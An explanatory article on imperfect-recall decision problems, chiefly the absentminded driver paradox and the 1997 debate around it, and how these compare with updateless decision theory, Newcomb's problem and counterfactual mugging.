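# Imperfect-recall games and updateless decision theory: how much did game theory already have?

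## Choosing a plan and choosing an act

In game theory, a game has imperfect recall when a player can forget information or earlier acts that the player once knew about. Updateless decision theory, which dates from 2009, is a rule for rational choice under which an agent carries out the policy that looked best before the agent learned anything, even if the agent's present beliefs favour some other act. Economists and mathematicians developed the theory of imperfect recall, while updateless decision theory developed on LessWrong, an online forum where many members were thinking about how to design artificial intelligence. A person can settle on a whole plan beforehand or choose each act when its moment comes. These two methods usually lead to the same acts, and both subjects deal with what the person should do when they lead to different ones.

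Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, posed a sharp form of that question with the story of a driver who cannot tell one highway exit from the next. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) used the terms "planning stage" and "action stage". The planning stage comes before the problem begins, when a person can still choose a whole strategy, and the action stage comes during the problem, when the person must take a particular action.

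### A decision problem drawn as a tree

Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch after another until it reaches an end point, where a number gives the player's payoff. At some forks chance picks the branch, with probabilities the player knows, and at the others, called decision points, the player picks. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. She knows which set she is in but can only form a belief about which point she is at. Every point in the set must offer the same acts, since otherwise she could use the available acts to tell some of the points apart.

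In a small card game, a dealer turns up a card, red or black with equal chance, and shows it to the player. She may stop, collecting 2 if the card is red and nothing if it is black, or go on. If she goes on, the dealer hides the card and she must name its colour. She gets 3 for correctly naming red, 4 for correctly naming black, and nothing for a mistake.

A strategy, or policy, is a rule that assigns an act, or a lottery over acts, to every information set, including sets that the player will never reach if she follows it. Three kinds matter:

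- A pure strategy assigns one definite act to each information set.
- A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies. The player draws once, before play begins, and then follows whatever she drew.
- A behavioural strategy randomises afresh each time the player reaches an information set.

A player who wants the highest expected payoff never needs a mixed strategy. A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Whether the player needs a behavioural strategy depends on what they can remember.

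If the player in the card game remembers the colour when the dealer asks for it, she has perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall in terms of the player's record at each decision point, which is the sequence of information sets she has visited and acts she has taken. Recall is perfect when any two points in the same information set have the same record. With perfect recall the card game is trivial. She always goes on, names the colour she saw, and expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5.

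Now suppose she forgets the colour as soon as the dealer hides the card. The game then has imperfect recall, because the naming points after red and after black fall into one information set, although she once knew which branch she was on. Her best strategy is to stop after red, go on after black, and name black, which gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. Since she stops after red, she has to name the colour only when the card is black, so she does not need to remember it. Going on after both colours would bring at most 2.

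Absentmindedness is a kind of forgetting in which a single path passes through the same information set more than once. Suppose a patient should take exactly one tablet in the evening. She walks past the medicine cabinet twice and cannot tell the first pass from the second. One tablet is worth 1 to her, and none or two are worth 0. Her pure strategies are "always take" and "never take", and both yield 0. A mixed strategy chooses between these two at random, so it also yields 0. But if she randomises at each pass, taking a tablet with probability *q*, she takes exactly one with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which reaches ½ at *q* = ½. The mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising at each pass can beat every pure strategy only if the player is absentminded. Without absentmindedness, her expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities she gives to the acts at any one information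 set, so she can move all the weight to the best act and lose nothing. Repeating this at every set leaves her with a pure strategy that is at least as good.

Imperfect recall covers more than faulty memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might remember every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that the present one is the seventeenth. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act on different occasions, with instructions too simple, or communication too poor, to reflect everything the organisation once knew. In all cases, the player may not use a notebook or any other outside aid to keep information she would otherwise lose.

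### Why most game theory could ignore the timing

A strategy is planning-optimal, or ex ante optimal, if it has the highest expected payoff as judged at the planning stage, before play begins. It is time consistent if, at every information set the player actually reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the problem looks better to her given her beliefs at that point. By a standard result, a strategy under perfect recall is planning-optimal exactly when it is time consistent.

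The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. Pick an information set *X* that the player may reach, and split the expected payoff of her strategy *s* in two:

V(*s*) = (contribution of the paths that miss *X*) + P(*X*) × V(*s* given *X*)

Suppose that on arriving at *X* she finds a better way to play the rest. With perfect recall she will remember being at *X*, so every information set she meets later contains only points beyond *X*. Her revision therefore changes neither what happens on paths that miss *X* nor the probability of reaching *X*, which her earlier acts and chance have settled. It raises only the last term, so the revised strategy would already have looked better at the planning stage. A planning-optimal strategy thus can't be improved by such a revision.

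The converse also holds. Chance alone determines which information set the player reaches first, so her expected payoff at the planning stage is a weighted average of her expected payoffs at the possible first sets, with weights she cannot influence, plus a constant for any paths on which she never moves. She therefore cannot improve her overall payoff if she cannot improve her payoff at any of those sets.

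In the forgetful version of the card game, a change that looks better during play can lower the value of the whole strategy. Under the planning-optimal strategy, the player stops after red and collects 2. Once she has seen a red card, going on and naming red looks better, because it pays 3. But the naming point after red is in the same information set as the naming point after black, so a strategy that names red at one also names red at the other. At the planning stage, the revision gains ½ × 1 on the red branch and loses ½ × 4 on the black branch, so the strategy's value drops from 3 to 1.5. The player looking at a red card ignores the loss, since for her the black branch has not happened.

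This comparison assumes that the player can decide now what she will name later and have the decision stick, which is a generous assumption for someone who forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their definition of time consistency presumes she can commit herself to a future course of action. They offer the definition as a test of strategies, not as a description of how anyone decides.

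Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the two tests still coincide in any problem without absentmindedness that meets one further condition. The condition is that whenever a chance move has separated two points in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same information sets on the way to each. The forgetful card game violates it, since one route to the naming question runs through "I see red" and the other through "I see black". A problem in which the player forgets which of two doors she opened, with no chance move involved, satisfies it. Where the condition fails, a planning-optimal strategy can be time-inconsistent, and a time-consistent strategy can fail to be planning-optimal. Another of their examples, also free of absentmindedness, has a strategy of the second kind.

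Game theorists could accept all this because they seldom looked at such problems. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, and traditional game theory then left out imperfect recall. With perfect recall, nobody needs to ask whether the player decides before the game or during it, or whether she may revise her plan more than once along the way. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying to commentators in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, list such questions and call them "immaterial" for rational behaviour under perfect recall. Because the answers made no difference there, the standard game tree has no way to record them.

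### Updateless decision theory and two problems about prediction

Decision theorists on LessWrong reached the same gap by a different route. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked how a decision algorithm should choose its output, given an input that holds all its memories and observations. In his proposal, the algorithm considers every program it cares about that might contain it, works out how each would run under each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility over all of them. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian updating, it doesn't discard the programs that its input seems to rule out or rescale the probabilities of the rest. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, as did a repair that made the algorithm choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs instead of an output for the input at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless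 Decision Theory*, gives the procedure formally. Before using any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping and picks the best, then looks up the output for the input it has received. Updatelessness means following the policy that is best under the prior, without first conditioning on observations.

An updateless agent still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and a good policy usually does. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent must give a probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score tracks the share of red balls remaining, as a Bayesian would. In the forgetful card game, though, an updateless agent who sees a red card stops and takes the 2, because the strategy worth 3 under the prior prescribes it.

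Two problems in which nobody forgets anything did much to motivate the theory. The older is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the forecast was that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this. Whatever the opaque box now holds, taking both brings $1,000 more, yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always end up with more money than those who take both.

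Vladimir Nesov posed the second problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009, five months before Wei Dai's post, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a predictor whom the agent knows to be honest and accurate, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, so it is too late to sign a contract or make a promise, and the game will never recur. Paying now means losing $100 for nothing, though before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent pays. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it indicates. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent who follows either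 theory refuses when Omega asks, though the same agent would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

### The dispute

One claim is that game theory already had the lasting core of updatelessness, because solving a one-player game means finding the strategy with the highest expected payoff before play begins, and the player then only has to carry it out. The rival claim is that the decision-theoretic framing adds something. The first evidence for this comes from Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). His theory gives the same answer as planning-optimality for the driver, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry proposed a separate standard for the action stage when they could have told the driver to work out the plan again and follow it.

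Both claims assume that the advance plan is the right one to act on, but a third view holds that the agent need not follow it when the time comes to act. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they also said they had no firm view on how to resolve the driver's case. They noted in their reply to the commentators that Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman had both argued that a different strategy was reasonable. Causal decision theorists can take a similar view of Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their position, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, yet still irrational to take only one once the boxes are on the table.

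## The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home. He must take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. He knows that the two intersections look alike and that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Both intersections therefore lie in one information set, so any rule he adopts for one also applies to the other.

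### Two plans and no coin

Suppose first that the driver has no way to randomise. He has only two strategies. If he exits whenever he can, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he always continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1, so he plans to continue. Neither strategy gets him home, because he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second.

He sets off and comes to an intersection. His plan takes him through both intersections, so he assigns a probability of ½ to being at each. Exiting now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Continuing takes him to the motel from either intersection and is worth 1. Exiting now looks twice as good as the plan he made in the bar, although he has only reached an intersection, as he knew he would.

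If he acts on this thought, he gets 0, because he would have had the same thought at the first intersection and exited there. He may then realize that a driver who exits at every intersection never reaches the second one, so he must be at the first, where he should continue. But if that argument persuades him now, it would also have persuaded him at an earlier intersection. He is then equally likely to be at either one, so exiting looks attractive again and the reasoning repeats.

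Some commentators thought the version without randomising was uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that the paradox appears at full strength there, and that we can't assume the driver has a randomising device. The arithmetic gives some support to their reply. Exiting leaves the driver no later choice, so it is worth 2 whether he thinks he is revising his whole rule or only this one act. The randomised version needs a further assumption about what he controls.

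### Letting the driver randomise

Now give him a device, such as a biased coin, that makes him continue with probability *p* at each intersection he reaches. He ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − *p*, at home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and at the motel with probability *p*². Judged from the bar, his strategy is worth

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The planning-optimal strategy is therefore *p* = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even a fair coin is worth 5/4, more than either pure strategy.

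Randomising helps because a single path uses the same probability twice, which gives the squared term. Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 1 restates Isbell's result that randomising can be strictly better only with absentmindedness, and adds a converse. For any decision tree with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs at the end points makes a behavioural strategy strictly better than every pure one. To construct these payoffs, they pick an end point that, like the driver's home, can be reached only by acting differently on two visits to the same information set. They give it a payoff of 1 and every other end point 0. No pure strategy reaches that end point, but a player who gives every act some probability sometimes does.

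With *p* = 2/3, the driver needs a belief about which intersection he is at. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three. Over many trips, he therefore reaches the first three times for every two times he reaches the second, so it seems natural to give the first a probability of 3/5.

Write *a* for this probability. The driver now asks which *p* would be best from here on, supposing that he will use it at this intersection and at the next one if there is a next one. If he is at the first intersection, the whole problem still lies ahead of him and *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, *p* is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

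W(*p*) = *a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*)

The slope is 7*a* − 3 − 6*ap*, so the best choice is

*p* = (7*a* − 3) / (6*a*)

or zero if *a* is below 3/7. The formula gives 2/3 only when *a* = 1, that is, when the driver is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection. With *a* = 3/5 it gives *p* = 1/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, works out how the two strategies compare from the road: the plan looks worth 8/5 and the revision 9/5. In fact every *p* strictly between 0 and 2/3 looks better than the plan from there. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at each intersection averages only 1 per trip, no more than he would get by never exiting at all.

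The revised probability also changes when he recalculates. If he continues with probability 1/3, he reaches the second intersection less often, so his belief in being at the first rises to 3/4, and the formula now gives *p* = 1/2. For a driver who has been continuing with probability *q*, *a* = 1/(1 + *q*), and the formula reduces to a new *p* of 2/3 − *q*/2. Starting from the plan's 2/3, repeated recalculation gives 1/3, 1/2, 5/12, 11/24, and so on, with each step halving the distance to 4/9.

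| Probability of continuing | Value judged from the bar | Belief in being at the first intersection | Best *p* on recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

At 4/9 the recalculation returns the strategy the driver already has, so *p* = 4/9 is the only time-consistent strategy. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a LessWrong reference page, reaches it by the same route. It is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who insists on time consistency gives up 4/27 per trip. (Piccione and Rubinstein mostly speak of the probability of exiting, which is 1/3 for the plan and 5/9 for the time-consistent strategy. One passage in their paper and one in their reply mistakenly swap exiting and continuing.)

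The driver's best plan is random, but Piccione and Rubinstein give another example in which the same problem arises with a deterministic best plan. A player passes twice through one information set, choosing L or R each time, and then makes a last choice of L or R at a second set. She gets 1 for L, L, L and 3 for L, R, R, and nothing otherwise. Even with randomising allowed, her best plan is to choose L throughout, for a payoff of 1. But when she finds herself in the first set and gives her two possible positions equal probability, switching to R at both sets looks worth 1.5.

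### Two principles that collide

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to two conflicting principles, each of which looks hard to give up. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless her information or preferences have changed. The driver's preferences are constant, and he knew he would reach an intersection, so by this principle he keeps to his plan. The second is that a person should always maximise expected payoff given her current beliefs. By this principle he abandons the plan.

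Economists had long known that people make plans and later abandon them, but the two principles don't conflict in those cases. Robert Strotz studied people whose tastes change over time, such as someone who resolves in January to save a bonus due in June but would rather spend it when June comes. In other cases, a person learns something about the outcome of a chance event. The first principle makes exceptions for both kinds of change, so it no longer applies. In the driver's case, nothing happens between the plan and the act except that the occasion for carrying out the plan arrives.

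Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver does learn something when he reaches an intersection. They divide each trip into two periods and let the driver be uncertain which one he is in. He could then be in the second period and already off the highway, in the disastrous area, having taken the first exit. Seeing an intersection rules that out. If he initially considered the two periods equally likely, ordinary Bayesian updating gives the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + *p*), the same 3/5 as before when *p* = 2/3. Milano and Perea also let this belief vary with the *p* he is considering, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein fix it at the value given by the old plan. The best *p*, as judged at an intersection, is then √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Milano and Perea accept that this differs from the plan and regard the change of mind as rational.

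This shows that the driver on the road can exclude something, but it is less clear that the first principle should make an exception for it. In the bar he could already predict with certainty that he would come to an intersection and exclude exactly that possibility. And if he follows Milano and Perea's advice at every intersection, he averages about 1.28 a trip, which is more than 32/27 but less than the 4/3 he would get from the plan.

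Piccione and Rubinstein also questioned the other principle, that the driver should maximise expected payoff given consistent beliefs. It draws on Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, in which a state of the world must not depend on what the agent does. But whether "I am at the second intersection" is true depends on what the driver did at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that one possible response is to give up the principle in situations like this, though they don't commit themselves to it.

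In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein turned the conflict into a test. The driver has a program that computes the rational *p* for him. At an intersection, once the program has produced its output, he may type Y to accept it, or N to replace the program with one that makes him continue with some other stated probability from then on. Presumably anyone who trusts the program to be rational should always type Y. But if the output is 2/3, and he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing N gives him a higher expected payoff when the alternative is, say, 1/3. An output of 4/9 is the only one that never gives him a reason to type N. Piccione and Rubinstein don't treat this as a vindication of 4/9, and remark that it is easy to devise tests that 4/9 fails.

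### Two rules for the driver's belief

The figure of 3/5 is a self-locating belief, a belief about which decision point, time or copy one now is. Piccione and Rubinstein derive it from a rule they call consistency, which assigns each decision point in the information set the probability of reaching it, divided by the sum of those probabilities over the whole set. For the driver this gives 1/(1 + 2/3). The rule looks like Bayes' formula, but the sum in the denominator exceeds one because a single trip can include both intersections. Each point therefore gets credence in proportion to how often the player expects to visit it.

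They also find a second rule, Z-consistency, reasonable. It divides the probability of each complete path through the tree equally among the points in the information set that lie on that path. When *p* = 2/3, the driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3, all of which goes to the first intersection. He reaches both intersections with probability 2/3, so each gets 1/3 from that case. The first intersection therefore gets 2/3 in total, compared with 3/5 under the frequency rule. Without absentmindedness, no path visits an information set twice, so the two rules agree.

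Even after the rule is changed, the driver still wants to leave the plan, at least as Piccione and Rubinstein set up the calculation. With *a* = 2/3, the recalculation formula gives *p* = 5/12. If he repeats it, updating his belief by path each time, he settles at *p* = 1/2, which is worth 5/4. This is closer to the plan than the result under the previous rule.

Schwarz objects that a driver who uses the path rule should use it throughout the calculation. The rule gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection, and half of that belongs to trips that end there. So if he is at the first intersection, he should expect to continue with probability 1/2, even though his coin has a 2/3 chance of making him continue. If the calculation includes this adjustment and the driver assumes that he chooses the same *p* at both intersections, every strategy is worth the same on the road as it was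 in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with a related observation. Under the frequency rule, the driver in the bar would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at the first intersection he would turn the same offer down because the trip now looks worth 8/5. Under the path rule, his valuation does not change. This is attractive, but it oddly requires him to distrust a coin whose chances he knows, on the supposition that he is at the first intersection.

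The case against the path rule comes from betting. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a fair chance move sends the player left or right. On the left she visits an information set once. On the right she visits it twice if she continues at the first visit, as she plans to. The frequency rule gives each of the three visits a probability of 1/3, while the path rule gives the left-hand visit 1/2 and each right-hand visit 1/4. Philosophers discuss nearly the same set-up as the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss decides whether a woman wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Halfers" give the single waking a probability of 1/2 and "thirders" give it 1/3, which is why the frequency rule is also called generalised thirding.

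Suppose that on every visit someone offers the player a bet that wins her $1.10 if she is on the left and loses her $1 otherwise. If she calculates by path, she expects to gain $0.55 − $0.50, or five cents, and accepts. Half the time she wins $1.10, but the other half she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses an average of 45 cents per game. A player who calculated by frequency would expect to lose about 30 cents per bet and would refuse.

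Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of" money pump, and the qualification is fair, since the player still comes out ahead half the time. Milano and Perea show how to make the loss certain. Here is their construction for a driver who continues with probability 2/3 and forms his beliefs by path:

- In the bar he takes a bet that pays him 2 if he gets past the first exit and costs him 3.50 if he leaves there.
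- At each intersection he takes a bet that costs him 1.25 if he gets past the first exit on this trip and pays him 3 if he does not.

By his own beliefs, each bet has an expected value of +1/6 when he accepts it. If he leaves at the first exit, he collects 3 and pays 3.50. If he gets past it, he collects 2 and pays 1.25 twice. Either way he loses 0.50. Milano and Perea prove that a driver avoids all such combinations of bets only if his odds on getting past the first exit double when he sees an intersection, as the frequency rule implies.

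*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) illustrates the same doubling with a passenger in a car that is equally likely to exit or continue at each of two intersections she can't tell apart. Before the trip, the chance of passing both is 1/4. At an intersection, she is at the first with probability 2/3 and at the second with probability 1/3, so the chance of passing both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an intersection. Buying at every intersection makes $5 per trip on average. Aumann and colleagues stress that this differs from the driver's puzzle, because the passenger's best policy for the intersections, judged in advance, still looks best when she gets there. The ticket that looks bad in advance is one bought at the start, which is a different purchase.

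The money pump depends on these bets repeating at each visit and on the player judging each one separately. If she instead decided in advance whether to accept the $1.10 bet whenever it came up, she would foresee the average loss of 45 cents and refuse, whatever she believed about her location. The money pump therefore counts against combining path beliefs with bet-by-bet choice, but it doesn't refute the beliefs themselves. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted the frequency rule for their analysis but said they had no firm view about which rule was right.

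### Plans that fail without absentmindedness

A player can also find a good plan unattractive in a problem where no path visits an information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2 works like the forgetful card game, with penalties for wrong answers. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call it the "match-nature" game. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the player sees which. She can stop and collect 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets which way chance moved and must choose L or R. If chance moved left, L yields 3 and R yields −6; if it moved right, L yields −2 and R yields 4.

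Her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and choose R, which is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. When she sees chance move left, however, she would get 3 by going on and choosing L, but only 2 by following the plan. The opposite plan, to go on after left, stop after right and choose L, is worth 2.5, and when she sees chance move right, she would rather go on and choose R for 4. Halpern and Pass observe that no strategy looks best to her at both points, so she has no time-consistent strategy, whereas the driver had one, though it was poor.

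If she switches plans whenever a switch looks good, she ends up choosing L after chance moves left and R after chance moves right. No strategy in the game allows this, because she makes both choices in the same information set. Halpern argued in the 1997 debate that when she can switch like this, the information sets misdescribe what she knows. If she always knows which strategy she is following, and switches after only one of chance's two moves, she can infer from her strategy which move chance made.

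Proposition 2 is the result described earlier that planning-optimal and time-consistent strategies coincide if there is no absentmindedness and a condition on chance moves holds. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli puts the condition more simply in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997): the player always remembers what she knew about chance moves, but may forget her own choices.

Forgetting her own choices does the player no harm, because she can work them out from her plan. Suppose that at some information set *X* she finds a better way to play the rest of the problem. She can't adopt it in advance if some later set mixes points beyond *X* with points on paths that miss *X*, since she would be changing her behaviour at both kinds of point. But under the condition, the paths to two such points must have split at one of her own moves, not at a chance move. By Proposition 1 she loses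 nothing by following a pure strategy, which takes only one branch at that move and so never reaches both points. She can therefore fit her act at the mixed set to the point she does reach. The improvement was thus already available at the planning stage, and a strategy that leaves room for it was never planning-optimal. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) relies on the same agreement between the two tests for a similar class of games with several players, in which every lapse of memory comes from a player forgetting her own actions.

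The driver's problem has no chance moves, so it trivially meets the condition on them. The failure there comes from absentmindedness alone, whereas in Example 2 it comes entirely from the forgotten chance move.

Battigalli doubts that the optimal plan in a problem like Example 2 should be called inconsistent. When the player sees chance move left and considers going on to choose L, she has to assume that she will choose L later. But by then she will have forgotten the left move and any change of plan she made because of it. Having noticed no deviation, she will assume that she kept to the original plan, infer that chance moved right, and choose R, which would bring her −6. Battigalli says that if she can alter what she will later think, the tree should include that option, which would make it a different decision problem.

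Piccione and Rubinstein answered with a battlefield analogy. A field officer who can see the enemy may be unable to describe what he sees to an artillery officer who cannot, yet still be able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may be unable to memorise a long report yet remember the conclusion she drew from it. This seems right about people, but it partly concedes Battigalli's point, since an order that depends on a chance outcome carries information about that outcome, and Example 2 has no move for sending one. The driver's recalculation depends on a similar ability, because he assumes that the *p* he settles on at one intersection will also apply at the next. Aumann, Hart and Perry drop that assumption in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where their test of action-optimality lets him change only his current action.

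## How game theorists answered the paradox

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the driver's story in 1997 with a symposium of responses. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses by whether there is a planning stage before the trip and whether the driver, at one intersection, can control what he will do at a later one. Their own recalculation had assumed both. The driver makes a plan in the bar, and at an intersection he reviews it as if the *p* he picks now will govern the rest of the trip.

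Most respondents limited that second yes in some way, and four of the papers concluded that *p* = 2/3 is the consistent rule for the driver. Their arguments were quite different, and some also allow strategies that nobody would choose in the bar.

### Changing one act at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry start from two observations. The driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, and he knows that whatever reasoning leads him to an action there will lead him to the same action at the other intersection. The first observation means that he compares his possible actions while holding his action at the other intersection fixed, and the second means that the action he chooses must match the one he held fixed.

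Suppose he expects to continue with probability *q* at the other intersection. By the frequency rule, he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + *q*) and at the second with probability *q*/(1 + *q*). If he is at the first, continuing takes him to the second, where he will average 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*, so continuing now with probability *p* is worth *p*(4 − 3*q*). If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

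[*p*(4 − 3*q*) + *q*(4 − 3*p*)] / (1 + *q*)

For a fixed *q* this is a straight line in *p*, and its slope has the sign of 4 − 6*q*. If *q* is below 2/3, the line rises and he should continue for certain. If *q* is above 2/3, it falls and he should certainly exit. Either way his best act differs from what he supposed he would do at the other intersection. Only at *q* = 2/3 is the line flat. Every *p* is then worth 8/5, so 2/3 is as good as anything else, and it is the only probability that satisfies both observations. The plan made in the bar is action-optimal, and Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude that there is no paradox. (Their opinion of Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis softened a little in revision. An early abstract of *The Absent-Minded Driver* calls it "unsound" and the later one "questionable".)

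The flat line is also a weakness. Schwarz points out that a driver who is sure he would use 2/3 at the other intersection has no reason to use it at this one, since every coin is equally good. He also knows that he would be just as indifferent at the other intersection, so it is unclear why he should be sure that he would use 2/3 there. Aumann, Hart and Perry can answer that he settled on 2/3 in the bar and has no reason to depart from it. But that answer depends entirely on the planning stage, so a driver who wakes up on the highway without a plan can't use it.

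Schwarz has two further complaints. The first is that when the driver has no coin, neither pure strategy is action-optimal, even though continuing is plainly the better plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry set that version aside as uninteresting, but Schwarz agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein that they shouldn't. The second complaint is that the method fails if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. This is mistaken, because the slope then has the sign of 3 − 6*q*, which is zero at *q* = ½, and ½ is also the best plan to make at the bar.

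This agreement follows from a general result, discussed later, that a planning-optimal strategy is also action-optimal if the player can randomise. The result depends on how the problem represents what the player knows. It holds in the standard trees that everyone else in the debate used, where each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Board (2003) drops that assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and builds a counterexample.

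The converse fails, and Aumann, Hart and Perry supplied the example themselves. Put three identical-looking intersections on the highway. The exits are worth 7, 0 and 22 in order, and passing all three is worth 2. Judged from the bar, continuing with probability *p* is worth

7(1 − *p*) + 22*p*²(1 − *p*) + 2*p*³ = 7 − 7*p* + 22*p*² − 20*p*³

The best plan is *p* = 0, which means leaving at the first exit and collecting 7. At the action stage, with behaviour elsewhere fixed at *q*, the slope of the expected payoff in *p* has the same sign as −7 + 44*q* − 60*q*². This is negative at *q* = 0, so the best plan passes the action-stage test. The slope is zero at *q* = 7/30 and *q* = ½, so those two plans also pass.

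| Action-optimal probability of continuing | Value judged from the bar | Value judged at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| ½ | 6.5 | about 7.14 |

It is odd that the middle row passes a test of rationality, because judged from the bar, 7/30 is worse than any probability slightly above or below it. The last row is more tempting, because at an intersection, a driver who uses ½ expects more than one who follows the best plan. He might already be at the third intersection, where tossing a fair coin is worth 12.

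So why shouldn't he use ½? Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that there is only one player here, who acts at different times and had better coordinate his actions, and that because of his absentmindedness he can do so only before he starts out. In the bar he should choose 0. If by mistake he chose 7/30 or ½, then that is what he should do on the road. If he chose something else, or nothing at all, he will have "some hard thinking to do". Taken at face value, the remark makes action-optimality a check on a plan that the driver already has, and a poor way of finding one. (Members of LessWrong later quarrelled over whether it leaves the driver free to work out the plan again on the road.)

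Piccione and Rubinstein called the underlying assumption possible and even plausible, but saw no reason that anyone had to accept it. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed control over a future intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in reply what mysterious psychic process convinces the driver that changing his action now is a one-off, and gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

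This is a fair objection, since the second observation is that he will act alike in both places. It isn't decisive, because an act can be evidence about a later act without controlling it. The two sides also disagreed about what would count as showing a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario that displayed one. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be quite a feat to produce an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. A scenario won't contain a paradox if it must derive the driver's reasoning from consistent assumptions.

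### Splitting the driver in two

Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), also denied the driver any control over the other intersection, and he removed the planning stage. He replaced the driver with two agents who want the same thing. A fair random draw decides which agent reaches the first intersection, and the other agent reaches the second if the first agent continues. Neither agent knows which intersection he is at, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Since each agent acts at most once, no path passes twice through the same information set. Gilboa thought that modellers could and should set up every decision problem this way.

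If one agent continues with probability *p* and the other with *q*, their shared expected payoff is

½ × *p*(4 − 3*q*) + ½ × *q*(4 − 3*p*) = 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*

The slope in *p* is 2 − 3*q*, so the only equilibrium in which both agents use the same strategy is again 2/3. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other.) Its expected payoff is 4/3, the same as in the bar.

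Gilboa's game also helps explain the figure of 8/5. An agent might never act, because the other agent might exit at the first intersection, which pays 0. If both continue with probability 2/3, each agent gets to act with probability ½ + ½ × 2/3 = 5/6. An agent who finds himself at an intersection therefore learns something that raises his expected payoff from 4/3 to (4/3)/(5/6) = 8/5. The actual driver learns nothing from reaching an intersection, since he was certain to reach one.

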